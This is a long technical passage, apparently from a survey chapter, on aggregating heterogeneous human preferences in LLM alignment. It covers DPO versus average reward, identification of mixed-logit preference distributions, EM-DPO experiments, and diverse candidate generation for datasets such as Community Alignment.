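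Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) that DPO has the same dependence. In one of their examples, one of two equally common types of people gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other type gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward. DPO ranks it above the first when the third response makes up 2% of the responses sampled for comparison, but below the first when the third makes up 4%.

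Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys to see how often this might happen with real opinions. They estimated rewards for political groups from the answers, then calculated Borda counts while varying how often each option appeared in comparisons. The ranking could change for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top option could change for 136. These figures depend on the assumed choice model because the respondents never made pairwise choices, but they suggest that the problem can arise with real opinions. A developer who adds poor responses to a dataset to widen its support should check whether the ranking of the good responses has changed.

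### Why anonymous votes do not identify average reward

A better method of fitting cannot recover average reward from the same votes. If people choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, each of the following populations splits 50–50 between the religious reply and an equally detailed secular one.

| Population | Average b |
|---|---|
| Half have b = +2 and half have b = −2 | 0 |
| 20% have b = +6 and 80% have b = −0.51 | +0.79 |
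| 20% have b = −6 and 80% have b = +0.51 | −0.79 |

If a few people care intensely about prayer and the rest mildly dislike it, the religious reply has the higher average reward. If a few intensely dislike prayer and the rest mildly like it, the religious reply has the lower average reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even with unlimited anonymous comparisons, no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average reward. Their proof assumes that people choose without error, and Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any continuous choice curve.

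Asking everyone twice is also not enough to tell the three populations apart. It would distinguish the evenly divided population (τ = 0.58) from the other two (τ = 0.25), but not those two from each other, because they are mirror images with the same μ, τ and α.

The developer can learn more from votes with information about who is choosing. Shirali and colleagues consider data in which one person of each type labels every pair. Suppose there are two types, both choosing by the Bradley-Terry formula. The odds that both people pick response a rather than both picking b are the product of each person's odds of picking a over b. The logarithm of these odds is therefore the sum of the two people's differences in reward between a and b, which is twice the average difference. A developer can recover average reward by training only on the pairs where everyone agreed and rescaling the result.

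This wastes every label on which the types disagreed. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any DPO-style training objective that reliably finds the best policy must discard those labels. Fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results avoids this waste but requires training several models.

In a test with Llama-3-8B, three simulated types of user differed in how long they wanted responses to be. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the true average reward in 89.6% of test cases, and one trained on unanimous labels agreed in 93.9%. Ignoring the differences between users lowered agreement only modestly here, but the types disagreed only about length.

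### The case for learning an aggregate anyway

Developers often have to give everyone the same policy because they do not know which type of person is asking. Shirali and colleagues add that a shared policy may be better even when developers could personalize, for example when a common standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Many comparisons also have one clearly better answer, such as a correct answer paired with a wrong one. When nearly everyone prefers that answer, the Borda count and average reward will usually favor the same response.

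Shirali and colleagues argue that a developer who wants an aggregate should use average reward. Comparisons leave the zero point of each person's rewards arbitrary, so the developer cannot tell whose reward is lowest, and a rule such as maximizing the worst-off person's reward has no definite answer. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards, plus a constant, give the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the choices. Giving everyone equal weight is the natural choice among these.

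Averaging annotators' rewards with equal weights gives more influence to those who answer consistently, who may not be the people with the most at stake. The Bradley-Terry model measures differences in reward relative to the noise in a person's answers, so it assigns larger differences to a consistent annotator than to a careless one with the same concerns.

The Borda count limits this influence because each person can contribute at most one full win to any comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this limit can be an advantage, since a policy that caters to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. In the population where 20% have b = +6, average reward favors the religious reply even though 80% of people lean against it.

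The Borda count gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example with A, B and C, the 55% who prefer A could put it back in first place by claiming to prefer C to B.

Anyone who accepts the Borda count as the goal still has to decide which responses to compare. A defensible choice is the responses the assistant might realistically give, in fixed proportions, so that a response's score is its chance of beating a plausible alternative. If the proportions depend only on which responses were easiest to sample, the ranking will also be affected by ease of sampling.

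## Recovering the spread of preferences across people

Average reward and the Borda count both reduce a population to one number per response. A developer who wants to know how many users would welcome a prayer, how many would resent it, and how strongly they feel needs the whole distribution of b. Anonymous votes on a single pair reveal very little about that distribution, but votes on many different comparisons can reveal much more if the developer assumes the logit form and asks the right kind of question.

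### The random coefficients logit

Economists usually describe such populations with the random coefficients logit, or mixed logit. Each person has their own vector of feature weights β and chooses by the usual logit formula given those weights. The share of people who pick response j from a set is then an average over the population:

P(j chosen) = ∫ [ exp(β·φ(j)) / Σₖ exp(β·φ(k)) ] f(β) dβ,

where φ(j) is the feature vector of response j, the sum runs over every response in the set, and f is the density of the weights. In the grief example, β has two entries, the weight on detail and b. Everyone has a weight of 0.5 on detail, and f puts half the population at b = +2 and half at b = −2.

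The model dates from 1980, when two teams used it to study demand for cars, and hundreds of studies have used it since. For almost 30 years, researchers mostly assumed a particular shape for f, often a normal distribution, and nobody had proved that choices alone could determine the shape. In the grief example, assuming a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as b would put 38% of people within one unit of indifference, when nobody is that close.

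### Reading the moments from small differences

Bajari, Fox and colleagues (2009), in *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified*, proved that choices among three or more options do determine f. Their proof recovers the moments of the weights one at a time, starting with the average of b and then the average of b².

Take three equally detailed replies to the grieving user, two of them secular and one with religiosity t. A person with weight b picks the religious reply with probability g(tb), where g(u) = eᵘ / (eᵘ + 2). The share of the population that picks it, P(t), is the average of g(tb). Each time we differentiate with respect to t, the chain rule brings out another factor of b, so at t = 0 the k-th derivative is

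P⁽ᵏ⁾(0) = g⁽ᵏ⁾(0) × E[bᵏ].

The developer can measure the left side by watching how the share changes as t moves away from zero. The function g is known, so dividing by its derivative gives the moment. Here g′(0) = 2/9 and g″(0) = 2/27, which means that for small t

P(t) ≈ 1/3 + (2/9) E[b] t + (1/27) E[b²] t².

The slope measures the average preference for religion, and the curvature measures how widely preferences spread around indifference. In the grief example, E[b] = 0 and E[b²] = 4, so the share bends upward from one third. If everyone were indifferent, the share would stay flat. With several features, mixed derivatives give joint moments, such as the average product of two weights.

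The division only works if every derivative of g at zero is nonzero. When the religious reply has J rivals, the k-th derivative is a polynomial in J multiplied by factors that are never zero. The polynomial has integer coefficients, and the first and last are 1 or −1. Its only possible integer roots are therefore 1 and −1, so every derivative is nonzero when J is at least 2. The moments must also determine the distribution, which they do if they don't grow too fast. The moments of the normal distribution and of any bounded distribution meet this condition.

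The proof works even if religiosity varies only within a tiny interval around zero, as long as it varies continuously and people's weights are independent of the replies they see. That independence fails if, for instance, religious annotators write prompts that draw out religious replies. Continuity is also a problem for text. Religiosity can range from a passing mention of God to a full prayer, but many features are either present or absent, and Bajari and colleagues knew of no work on random weights for such features.

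A tiny interval is enough only with unlimited data. The table shows how often the religious reply wins against two equally detailed secular ones in the grief example, and roughly how many votes it takes for the 95% margin of error to shrink to the gap between that win rate and 33.3%.

| Religiosity of the religious reply | Share choosing it | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.5% | 110 |
| 0.5 | 36.6% | 850 |
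| 0.1 | 33.5% | 390,000 |

Developers should therefore use large differences, although this makes the estimates depend more on the logit form being right far from zero.

### Similar replies and changing moods

The win rate of 42.5% has other possible explanations. If everyone were indifferent to religion and the noise affected the three replies in the same way, each would win a third of the time, whatever the distribution of the noise. But two secular replies from the same language model may be near-duplicates. The noise would then not affect all three in the same way, and the win rates could differ from a third even if everyone were indifferent.

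Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem, which Scheid, Wan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling*. A commuter takes a car half the time and a blue bus half the time. A new red bus, identical except for its color, should mostly replace trips on the blue bus. The logit model instead predicts that the commuter will take each option a third of the time, which cuts car trips by a third.

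In the grief example, the religious reply corresponds to the car. If nobody cares about religion and the two secular replies are identical, the religious reply wins half the time. If the secular replies are only similar, it wins between a third and a half of the time. Under the nested logit, a standard extension that allows correlated noise, a correlation of about 0.8 between the two secular replies gives the religious reply 42.5% of the votes. A developer can test whether similarity explains this share by replacing the religious reply with a third secular one of equal quality, written from scratch. If that reply also wins far more than a third of the votes, the similarity between the other two is probably the cause.

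Changes in mood are harder to rule out as a source of the variation. As Scheid and colleagues note, the components of a mixed logit can represent different people or different states of one person. If everyone's b switched between +2 and −2 from day to day, the religious reply would still win 42.5% of the time. With one answer per person, we can learn how b varies across answers, but we can learn how much of that variation lies between people only by linking answers from the same person, for example by repeating questions.

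### Two options and mirror-image preferences

The argument about polynomials does not cover pairwise comparisons, where J = 1. In this case g is the logistic function σ, and Bajari and colleagues point out that all its even derivatives are zero at zero. Small differences between two replies therefore reveal the averages of b and b³ but not the average of b².

Large differences do not help if people are exact opposites. Since σ(u) − 1/2 changes sign when u does, a person with weights β and a person with weights −β depart from 50% by equal and opposite amounts on every pair. If x is the feature difference, averaging over the population gives

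P(x) − 1/2 = 1/2 ∫ (σ(β·x) − 1/2) (f(β) − f(−β)) dβ.

The density f affects the vote probabilities only through f(β) − f(−β), so pairwise votes cannot distinguish two populations for which this difference is the same. If the moments don't grow too fast, varied enough votes determine the difference, because the odd derivatives of the vote probability give all the odd moments.

The developer can therefore divide the population into a net part and a canceling part. The net part is the excess of people with weights β over people with weights −β, and the developer can infer both its size and its weights from the votes. The canceling part is everyone else, and it splits 50–50 on every pair. The developer can infer its size too, but not whether it contains indifferent people or equal numbers of people with opposite weights.

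Suppose that compared replies differ only in religiosity, and that 70% of people have b = +2 and 30% have b = −2. The opponents cancel an equal number of supporters, which leaves a net 40% with b = +2. A population in which 40% have b = +2 and 60% are indifferent would therefore produce the same votes at every level of religiosity. In both populations, a reply with a full prayer beats one with no prayer 65% of the time.

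Opposing preferences cancel out only if people disagree about every feature that varies. Everyone in the grief example likes detail, so their preferences don't fully cancel, and pairs that vary both detail and religion can reveal the split over religion. This explains the previous section's gap between 55% and 62% when the religious reply has one more unit of detail than the secular one. The extra detail matters less in a divided population because most people already strongly prefer one of the replies. It raises a supporter's chance of picking the religious reply from 88% to 92% and an opponent's from 12% to 18%, but would raise an indifferent person's from 50% to 62%.

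About 200 votes are enough to detect this gap by the standard used in the table. If the extra detail is only 0.1 units, the gap shrinks from 6.9 to 0.7 percentage points, and the developer needs about 18,000 votes. Pairs matched closely on quality therefore provide little evidence about disagreement.

More generally, suppose one weight has the same sign for everyone. Then f(−β) is zero wherever f(β) is positive, so the two don't cancel, and sufficiently varied pairwise votes determine the whole of f. Bajari and colleagues get a result for two options by assuming instead that people's weights on different features are statistically independent. If w is the weight on detail, the average of b² is then the average of wb² divided by the average of w, and pairwise votes determine both. Independence holds in the grief example because everyone has the same w. It could fail in a real population, because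 people who want a prayer may well care less about practical advice.

Both routes rely on the logistic curve. Annotators who were indifferent to religion but gave only 43% as much attention when one reply was religious would also pick the more detailed religious reply 55% of the time.

### Doing without the logit form

Economists can recover the spread of preferences without assuming a distribution for the noise, but they need much more varied data. Ichimura and Thompson did so for choices between two options in the 1990s. According to Bajari and colleagues, their method requires that every feature vary over an unlimited range and that at least one weight have the same sign for everyone.

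In the grief example, suppose a secular reply has d more units of detail than a religious one, and everyone values a unit of detail at 0.5. A person picks the secular reply if 0.5d is greater than b plus their noise. The share who pick it is therefore the share of people for whom b plus noise is below 0.5d, so each value of d gives one point on the distribution of b plus noise. If d never goes beyond three units in either direction, the developer learns how many people lie below −1.5, how many lie above +1.5, and how the rest are distributed in between, but not how far outside that range anyone lies. The vote shares also stop tracking this distribution correctly if some annotators dislike detail, because adding detail to a reply then gains some votes and loses others.

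Tracing out the distribution this way still leaves b mixed with the noise. The developer can separate them by varying religiosity, because a reply with religiosity 0.5 halves the contribution of b without changing the noise. The formal argument uses Cramér and Wold's theorem that the distributions of all weighted sums of several random variables determine their joint distribution.

*A Note on Nonparametric Identification of Distributions of Random Coefficients* (Fox, 2017) extends the result to three or more options. Each option needs a feature that varies without limit, and the weight on that feature must have the same sign for everyone. Fox calls such conditions "not particularly attractive" but shows that some version of them is unavoidable. If the noise can take any value and the developer wants to recover its whole distribution, the feature used to recover it must also reach every value.

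Berry and Haile (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Multinomial Choice Demand Models with Heterogeneous Consumers*, also drop the assumption that utility is a weighted sum of features. To identify the full distribution of utilities, they still need a measure for each option that varies widely, such as the distance from a person's home to each hospital or school. With less variation, they can identify only demand, meaning the share of people who would choose each option as the features change. Demand is enough to forecast votes, but a developer can't use it alone to work out how many users would lose from a change to the assistant, and by how much.

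In *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models*, Allen and Rehbeck (2020) assume that people's weights are independent of the noise, as the mixed logit does, but they do not assume a particular distribution for the noise. They can then recover the moments of the weights, up to a scale, even if no feature varies over an unlimited range. Their method needs less variation than Fox's because it does not recover the distribution of the noise.

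No feature of text is as convenient as distance. Length has the same limit here as in maximum score estimation, and some readers want brevity from the start. With preference data, the realistic options are usually to trust the logit form or to accept a range of answers.

### An experiment with opposed personalities

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) apply these results to language models in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. They prove that if half the population has weights β and half has −β, every pairwise vote splits evenly, whatever β is. They then restate the theorem about three options and conclude that developers should ask people to choose among three responses.

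The failure for two options occurs in populations where people's complete sets of weights mirror each other and cancel out. This is rare because most people prefer correct answers to wrong ones. It is more likely when a dataset contains only equally good responses that differ in ways people disagree about.

Chidambaram and colleagues also propose EM-DPO, a training method that assumes a fixed number of annotator types and trains one policy for each. It alternates between two steps. First it calculates the probability that each annotator belongs to each type, given their choices and the current policies. Then it updates the share of each type and retrains every policy by DPO, weighting each annotator's choices by those probabilities. If the types were b = +2 and b = −2 in equal numbers, an annotator would have an 88% probability of belonging to the first type after picking one religious reply,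 and 98% after picking two in a row.

To test the method, they used 990 short phrases describing behavior, each scored −1, 0 or +1 on one of five personality traits. They defined three artificial personalities by their weights on the traits. The first two were exact opposites, and each made up 30% of the population. The third made up the other 40%. Each simulated person made a single choice between two phrases or among three. By the calculation above, the two opposite groups cancel in pairwise votes, so the binary data would look the same if that 60% of the population were indifferent to everything.

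| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with known types and ample data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One policy for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

The table gives accuracy in predicting choices. Adding a third option raised accuracy for the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but left it almost 20 points below what training with known types achieved. It slightly lowered accuracy for the third personality, for which a single policy for everyone beat both versions of EM-DPO. Some of the improvement may be unrelated to identification, since picking the best of three phrases provides more information than picking the better of two. Giving the binary method twice as many simulated people would have helped check this.

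### Populations with only a few types

Anonymous pairwise votes can reveal more than the example of exact opposites suggests if the developer assumes that the population contains just two types. In *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) consider people who each follow one of two Bradley-Terry models, where each model can assign any reward to any response. They prove that votes on all pairs among five or more responses identify both sets of rewards and the share of each type, except for a set of populations of measure zero. The votes don't determine which type is labelled first, but this choice is arbitrary.

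Five responses could be enough because they give more equations than unknowns. Each of the two types has four differences in reward, which together with the share make nine unknowns, and the ten pairs of responses give one equation each. Four responses would give seven unknowns and only six equations. Counting alone does not guarantee a unique solution, because the equations are not linear. Zhang and colleagues rewrite them as polynomials, prove that under certain conditions almost all populations have the same number of solutions as one suitable numerical example, and then solve an example by computer.

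"Measure zero" means that a population drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost surely avoid the exceptional set. However, exactly opposed camps belong to this set. A population of 70% supporters and 30% opponents fits the same votes as one of 40% supporters and 60% indifferent people, and each contains two types. The same construction works for any pair of opposite types, whatever their shares. Populations close to the exceptional set are also hard to identify in practice. In the grief example with only 0.1 units of extra detail, the preferences don't cancel exactly, but it still takes 18,000 votes to distinguish them from indifference.

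The theorem also requires votes on every pair among the same five responses, but most preference datasets compare each response once. Fang and colleagues say many other questions about such mixtures are still open.

Having people choose among three responses at a time also helps here, reducing the number of responses Zhang and colleagues need from five to four. Tang (2020), in *Learning an Arbitrary Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits*, considers developers who ask about both pairs and triples. If the two types of people are equally common and the developer knows this, an earlier theorem of Chierichetti and colleagues implies that three responses are always enough, even when the two types have opposite preferences. If the shares are known but unequal, Tang proves that identification can fail only on a negligible set of cases.

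### Imprecise estimates and bounds

Even when the data identify f, a developer may not be able to estimate it well. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (Escanciano, 2016) shows that in the mixed logit with an unrestricted f, the choices carry zero Fisher information about the share of people whose weight lies below a given value. No estimator of this share can reach the usual rate, at which four times as much data halves the error. The same is true of the median and other quantiles.

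The spread of preferences is hard to recover because logit choice probabilities change smoothly with the weights. A person with b = +0.05 picks the religious reply 51% of the time, and a person with b = −0.05 picks it 49% of the time. Their votes hardly distinguish them, but only the second person counts toward the share of people who dislike prayer. Escanciano notes that in some related problems, such as removing smooth measurement error from data, the estimation error often shrinks only with the logarithm of the sample size. At that rate, halving the error from 1,000 observations takes a million observations. Assuming that there are two types of people, or that the weights are normally distributed, avoids this difficulty, but much of the precision then comes from the assumption.

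A real dataset also contains a finite number of different questions, whereas the theorem of Bajari and colleagues needs features that vary continuously. For such data, Scheid and colleagues leave the distribution of preferences unrestricted and ask which answers to a new question are compatible with the observed choice shares. They find the highest and lowest possible answers by solving two linear programs, which search over all distributions of preferences that reproduce the data.

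In the grief example, suppose the developer knows that everyone's weight on detail is 0.5, assumes nothing about the distribution of b, and has exact vote shares for two pairwise questions. The developer wants to predict how often the religious reply would win against two secular ones. If the only evidence is that a religious reply ties with an equally detailed secular one, that win rate can be anything from 33% to 50%. Adding the result for the pair with one extra unit of detail narrows the range to between 40% and 45%. Each population below fits both results.

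| Population | Equal detail | Extra detail | Against two secular replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% never pick the religious reply, 66% have b = 1.13 | 50% | 55.3% | 40.2% |
| 50% have b = −2, 50% have b = +2 | 50% | 55.3% | 42.5% |
| 61% have b = −1.49, 39% always pick the religious reply | 50% | 55.3% | 44.9% |

The prediction is fairly precise and rules out a population of indifferent people, so two questions are enough to show that people disagree. The share who dislike the religious reply is still very uncertain. It is 34% in the first row and 61% in the last, so two questions are not enough to show which side is larger.

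Scheid and colleagues prove that the number of types needed to reproduce any value in the range is at most two more than the number of independent restrictions from the data. They warn that searching only over a coarse grid of possible preferences can make the range look narrower than it is. They also show how, under further conditions, to put confidence intervals around each end of the range when the vote shares are estimates.

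### Several choices from each person

Recording who made each choice is often much cheaper than collecting more anonymous votes. Suppose every annotator judges two different pairs, each with a religious reply and an equally detailed secular one. In the grief example, 79% of people choose the same side both times, compared with 50% if everyone were indifferent. By the earlier standard, about eight people would be enough to detect this difference, though the approximation is rough for so few. With anonymous votes, it would take about 110 people choosing among three replies. Using two different pairs also keeps annotators from simply repeating a remembered answer, but it assumes that the same b applies to both pairs.

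A developer who knew that the camps were b = +2 and b = −2 could place nearly 99% of people in the right one by taking the majority of five such choices from each person. Estimating one person's b without that knowledge takes more choices. If b is 2, the standard error is still about 0.5 after 38 choices.

Chidambaram and colleagues point out that enough varied comparisons identify all of one person's weights, even if each comparison offers only two responses. The feature differences between the responses that person compares must have full rank, which takes at least as many comparisons as there are features. Nobody will make thousands of comparisons to reveal thousands of personal weights, so the developer has to assume that people share most of their preferences and differ in only a few ways.

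In *One for All*, Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022) calculate how much pooling people's answers reduces the number of questions each person must answer. In their model, each person has an ideal point in a space of d features and prefers items closer to it. Everyone measures distance in the same way, but the developer doesn't know how much each feature, or each pair of features, counts toward it. The distance measure has d(d + 1)/2 unknown numbers, and each ideal point has d. With ten features, one person alone would have to answer at least 65 questions, 55 for the distance measure and ten for the ideal point. With 55 people, 11 questions each can be enough.

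These counts assume that each answer gives the exact difference between two distances. Ordinary choices are noisier and require more questions, but Canal and colleagues show that sharing still reduces the number of questions per person from the order of d² to the order of d.

Adding annotators cannot reduce the number of comparisons needed from each person below d, because other people's answers don't reveal that person's ideal point. Each person's comparisons must also vary in every direction in which people may differ. For example, someone who judges ten pairs of secular replies reveals nothing about b, even if thousands of other annotators have judged religious ones.

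EM-DPO can also work with ordinary pairs when choices are linked. Chidambaram and colleagues used national survey results to simulate 1,500 users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, and had each answer 32 questions. EM-DPO separated preferred from rejected answers by a wider margin than a single policy for everyone did, in all four countries. It was more accurate than the single policy for Britain and Pakistan but slightly less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico.

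They then combined the separate policies into one meant to minimize the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is how much reward it loses compared with its own best policy. Because this is a difference between two rewards for the same group, the arbitrary zero point cancels, but the scale of each group's rewards still matters. The largest regret was 1.73 for the combined policy and 3.18 for ordinary DPO.

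## Generating responses on which people differ

A developer determines the support of the comparisons before anyone votes, by choosing how to generate the candidate responses. In the grief example, suppose the language model offers a prayer in 1% of its replies. If the developer samples both replies in each pair independently, about 2% of pairs are mixed, with one religious reply and one secular one, so 10,000 comparisons include about 200 that carry information about b. If the model offers a prayer only once in 10,000 replies, the same number of comparisons includes about two mixed pairs. Mixed pairs are inside the support in both cases, but in the second the developer would have to pay for about half a million comparisons to get 100 of them.

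*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) measures how serious this problem is. Its motivating example, a user struggling with a loss, is similar to the one used here.

### What people choose and what models write

The study uses two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion, family ties and authority, to secular-rational values, which emphasize reason and individual choice. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which favor autonomy, tolerance and participation. In a pilot with about 200 people from each of five countries, participants could write their own replies if they disliked those offered. These two dimensions best distinguished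 what people wanted.

The main survey had 15,000 participants, with nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with a wedding toast, and each participant saw 20 of them. For each prompt, participants chose among four short replies. One was the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers selected the other three from replies that the same model wrote when they asked it to vary its position on a particular value dimension. Two of these came from opposite ends of the dimension, and the third was balanced. About 70% of the prompts concerned the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions.

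A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. Average scores varied widely within every country but differed little between countries, perhaps because the prompts were not political.

The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts 20 times each, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer fell to one side of the balanced reply. Its judgments were correct for 80–91% of the curated replies, depending on language and dimension. In English, nearly all the models scored high on both secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of the human scores were at least as high as the lowest model scores on both dimensions.

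The 41% figure excludes every choice of the default reply, so it is not the share of people whom the models satisfy. Participants picked the default reply 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India, with the other countries in between. Including those choices moves the human scores toward self-expression, so the match would probably be better.

Some of the spread in human scores is also noise. A US participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions and chose the default for most of them, so only five or six choices measure both. If someone picked curated replies at random, their score after three choices would have a standard deviation of about 0.24. The models' scores average over many more prompts, so the models look more tightly clustered than the people.

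Another measurement in the study avoids both problems and is more relevant to collecting data. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four replies, the usual maximum in preference collection, and counted how many sets contained at least one reply expressing a given value. On average across models, 15% of sets contained a traditional reply and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. If every reply had the same independent chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4%. A developer would then need 23 replies to each prompt to have a 60% chance of getting at least one traditional reply, and more if traditional replies were concentrated among a few prompts.

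### Why higher temperatures and more models add little

Developers usually try to get varied responses by raising the temperature. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the temperature divides the log-odds between possible tokens. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between temperature and the values that responses expressed.

An experiment on much simpler tasks suggests why. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls. On some tasks of this kind, the log-odds between the top two answers were above 14. At log-odds of 14, the second answer appears less than once in a million calls at a temperature of 1, and about once in 1,100 at a temperature of 2, the highest the provider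 allows. Reaching a 70–30 split would take a temperature of about 17. In ordinary prose, a high temperature also makes all the other words more random, so the text may become incoherent long before the values it expresses change.

Much of this concentration comes from the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Jang and colleagues compared successive versions of OLMo-2, an open model, and measured the share of probability each version misplaced. It rose from 24% before this training to 32% after fine-tuning on good answers, 41% after DPO and 44% after reinforcement learning.

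Sampling from many models helps only if their responses differ in the relevant way. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They measured similarity by comparing embeddings, which gives scores of 0.1 to 0.2 for responses to unrelated requests. Responses from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a page about success and wealth.

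In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two sensible answers to the same request will be much more alike than answers to unrelated ones. They compared responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Against this fairer baseline, the excess similarity is real but much smaller than it first appeared.

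Newer models still give repetitive responses. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 responses compared it to a river. Among responses that gave a single metaphor, 85% did, so two of these picked at random would both use the river about 72% of the time. Time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics. Neither team collected human responses for comparison, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Even if the models reproduce human habits perfectly, a developer who wants to know how people feel about unusual metaphors still needs comparisons that include some.

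Preference data can also make the next round of candidates less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators favor responses to which a language model assigns higher probability, even among equally correct ones. A perfectly estimated reward would reproduce this preference, and more data would not remove it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* adds that optimizing a policy against the reward concentrates responses further and can amplify majority views. If the developer then samples new candidates from that policy, minority preferences become harder to measure with each round. This narrowing is not inevitable, since the fine-tuning study also found models whose output was more varied than the human text they were meant to match.

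### Asking for several responses at once

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes similar responses less likely to appear in the same set. They implement it with only a prompt, which asks one model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented response from 30% to 53%, although the prompt named neither value.

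When a model writes its second response in the same call as the first, it can see the first and avoid repeating it. It can't do this when the responses are sampled independently. The difference can be large. In an experiment by Jang and colleagues on five simple tasks, the model misplaced 52% of the probability on average when sampled in separate calls, but only 3% when it listed many draws in one call or stated the probabilities directly.

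Zhang and colleagues also ask for diverse values in their prompt, so their comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from writing the responses together. A related technique, verbalized sampling, is to request several responses with a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of requesting five jokes about coffee and their probabilities, then drawing from the list. The probabilities may be unnecessary, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that just asking for all the answers worked about as well in tests on simple questions with many answers.

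All these prompts depend on what the model treats as diverse. If a model associates diverse values with ambition, community and the environment, it may write four replies to the grieving user, none of which includes a prayer. Even with the new prompt, 40% of sets in the study had no traditional reply. A developer who knows that religion matters should explicitly ask for religious replies, then count how many sets contain one.

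### Training on wider candidate sets

Zhang and colleagues prepared three datasets from PRISM prompts to test whether wider candidate sets improve learning. In the first, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote four independent responses to each prompt. The second used PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models. In the third, Llama wrote all four responses together using the diversity prompt. A judge based on GPT-4o picked the response in each set that best expressed one chosen value, such as traditional values.

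The researchers adapted two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, using about 5,500 prompts. They tried four methods: showing the model ten examples in its prompt, fine-tuning on the chosen responses, DPO, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The same judge compared each adapted model with the original on 608 new prompts. A win rate of 50% means the adapted model expressed the value no more than the original did. The table gives the results for the smaller model after DPO.

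| Value | One model, separate samples | 21 models, separate samples | One model, four at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Having one model write four responses together gave better results than having 21 models write separately. This approach had the highest win rate in 31 of 32 cases across all values, methods and model sizes. The exception was the smaller model with examples of survival values in its prompt. Zhang and colleagues summarize the win rates after fine-tuning as about 70–90%, and 16 of the 24 results fall in that range. Most of the others are for secular-rational values, where the win rates were only 55–70%, probably because the original models already expressed those values.

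The earlier analysis of feature differences explains why the separately sampled data failed. When four responses express the same values, the judge sees a tie, which the researchers broke at random. The labels then contain almost no information about the value, whichever training method the developer uses. Using 21 models helped somewhat with survival values, raising win rates after fine-tuning to 60–65%, so the original PRISM responses contain some relevant variation.

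The GRPO results are less clear than the DPO results. Models trained on the separately sampled data tended to collapse, and some answered "no" to almost everything. The researchers often prevented collapse with a larger Kullback-Leibler penalty, which also lowers the win rate a model can reach.

Using one judge for both labeling and testing is reasonable for comparing candidate sets, because even an imperfect judge has consistent preferences to learn. But it makes the task easier than learning from people, because the judge considered a single value and ignored accuracy, tone and usefulness, while a real annotator weighs all of these. Each run also had only one set of preferences to learn, so the experiment does not show whether a developer could recover a mixture of opposed preferences from human votes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their negative result is stronger than their positive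 one. Failure on two such broad dimensions casts doubt on separately sampled data in general, but success on them does not guarantee success on others.

### The Community Alignment dataset

The same team used negatively correlated sampling to build Community Alignment, the dataset in which Movva and colleagues studied sustainability. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the five survey countries, and 66% of them are not in English. In each comparison, the annotator picks the best of four responses. At the start of a conversation, three come from the diversity prompt and one is Llama's default answer. In later turns, all four come from the diversity prompt.

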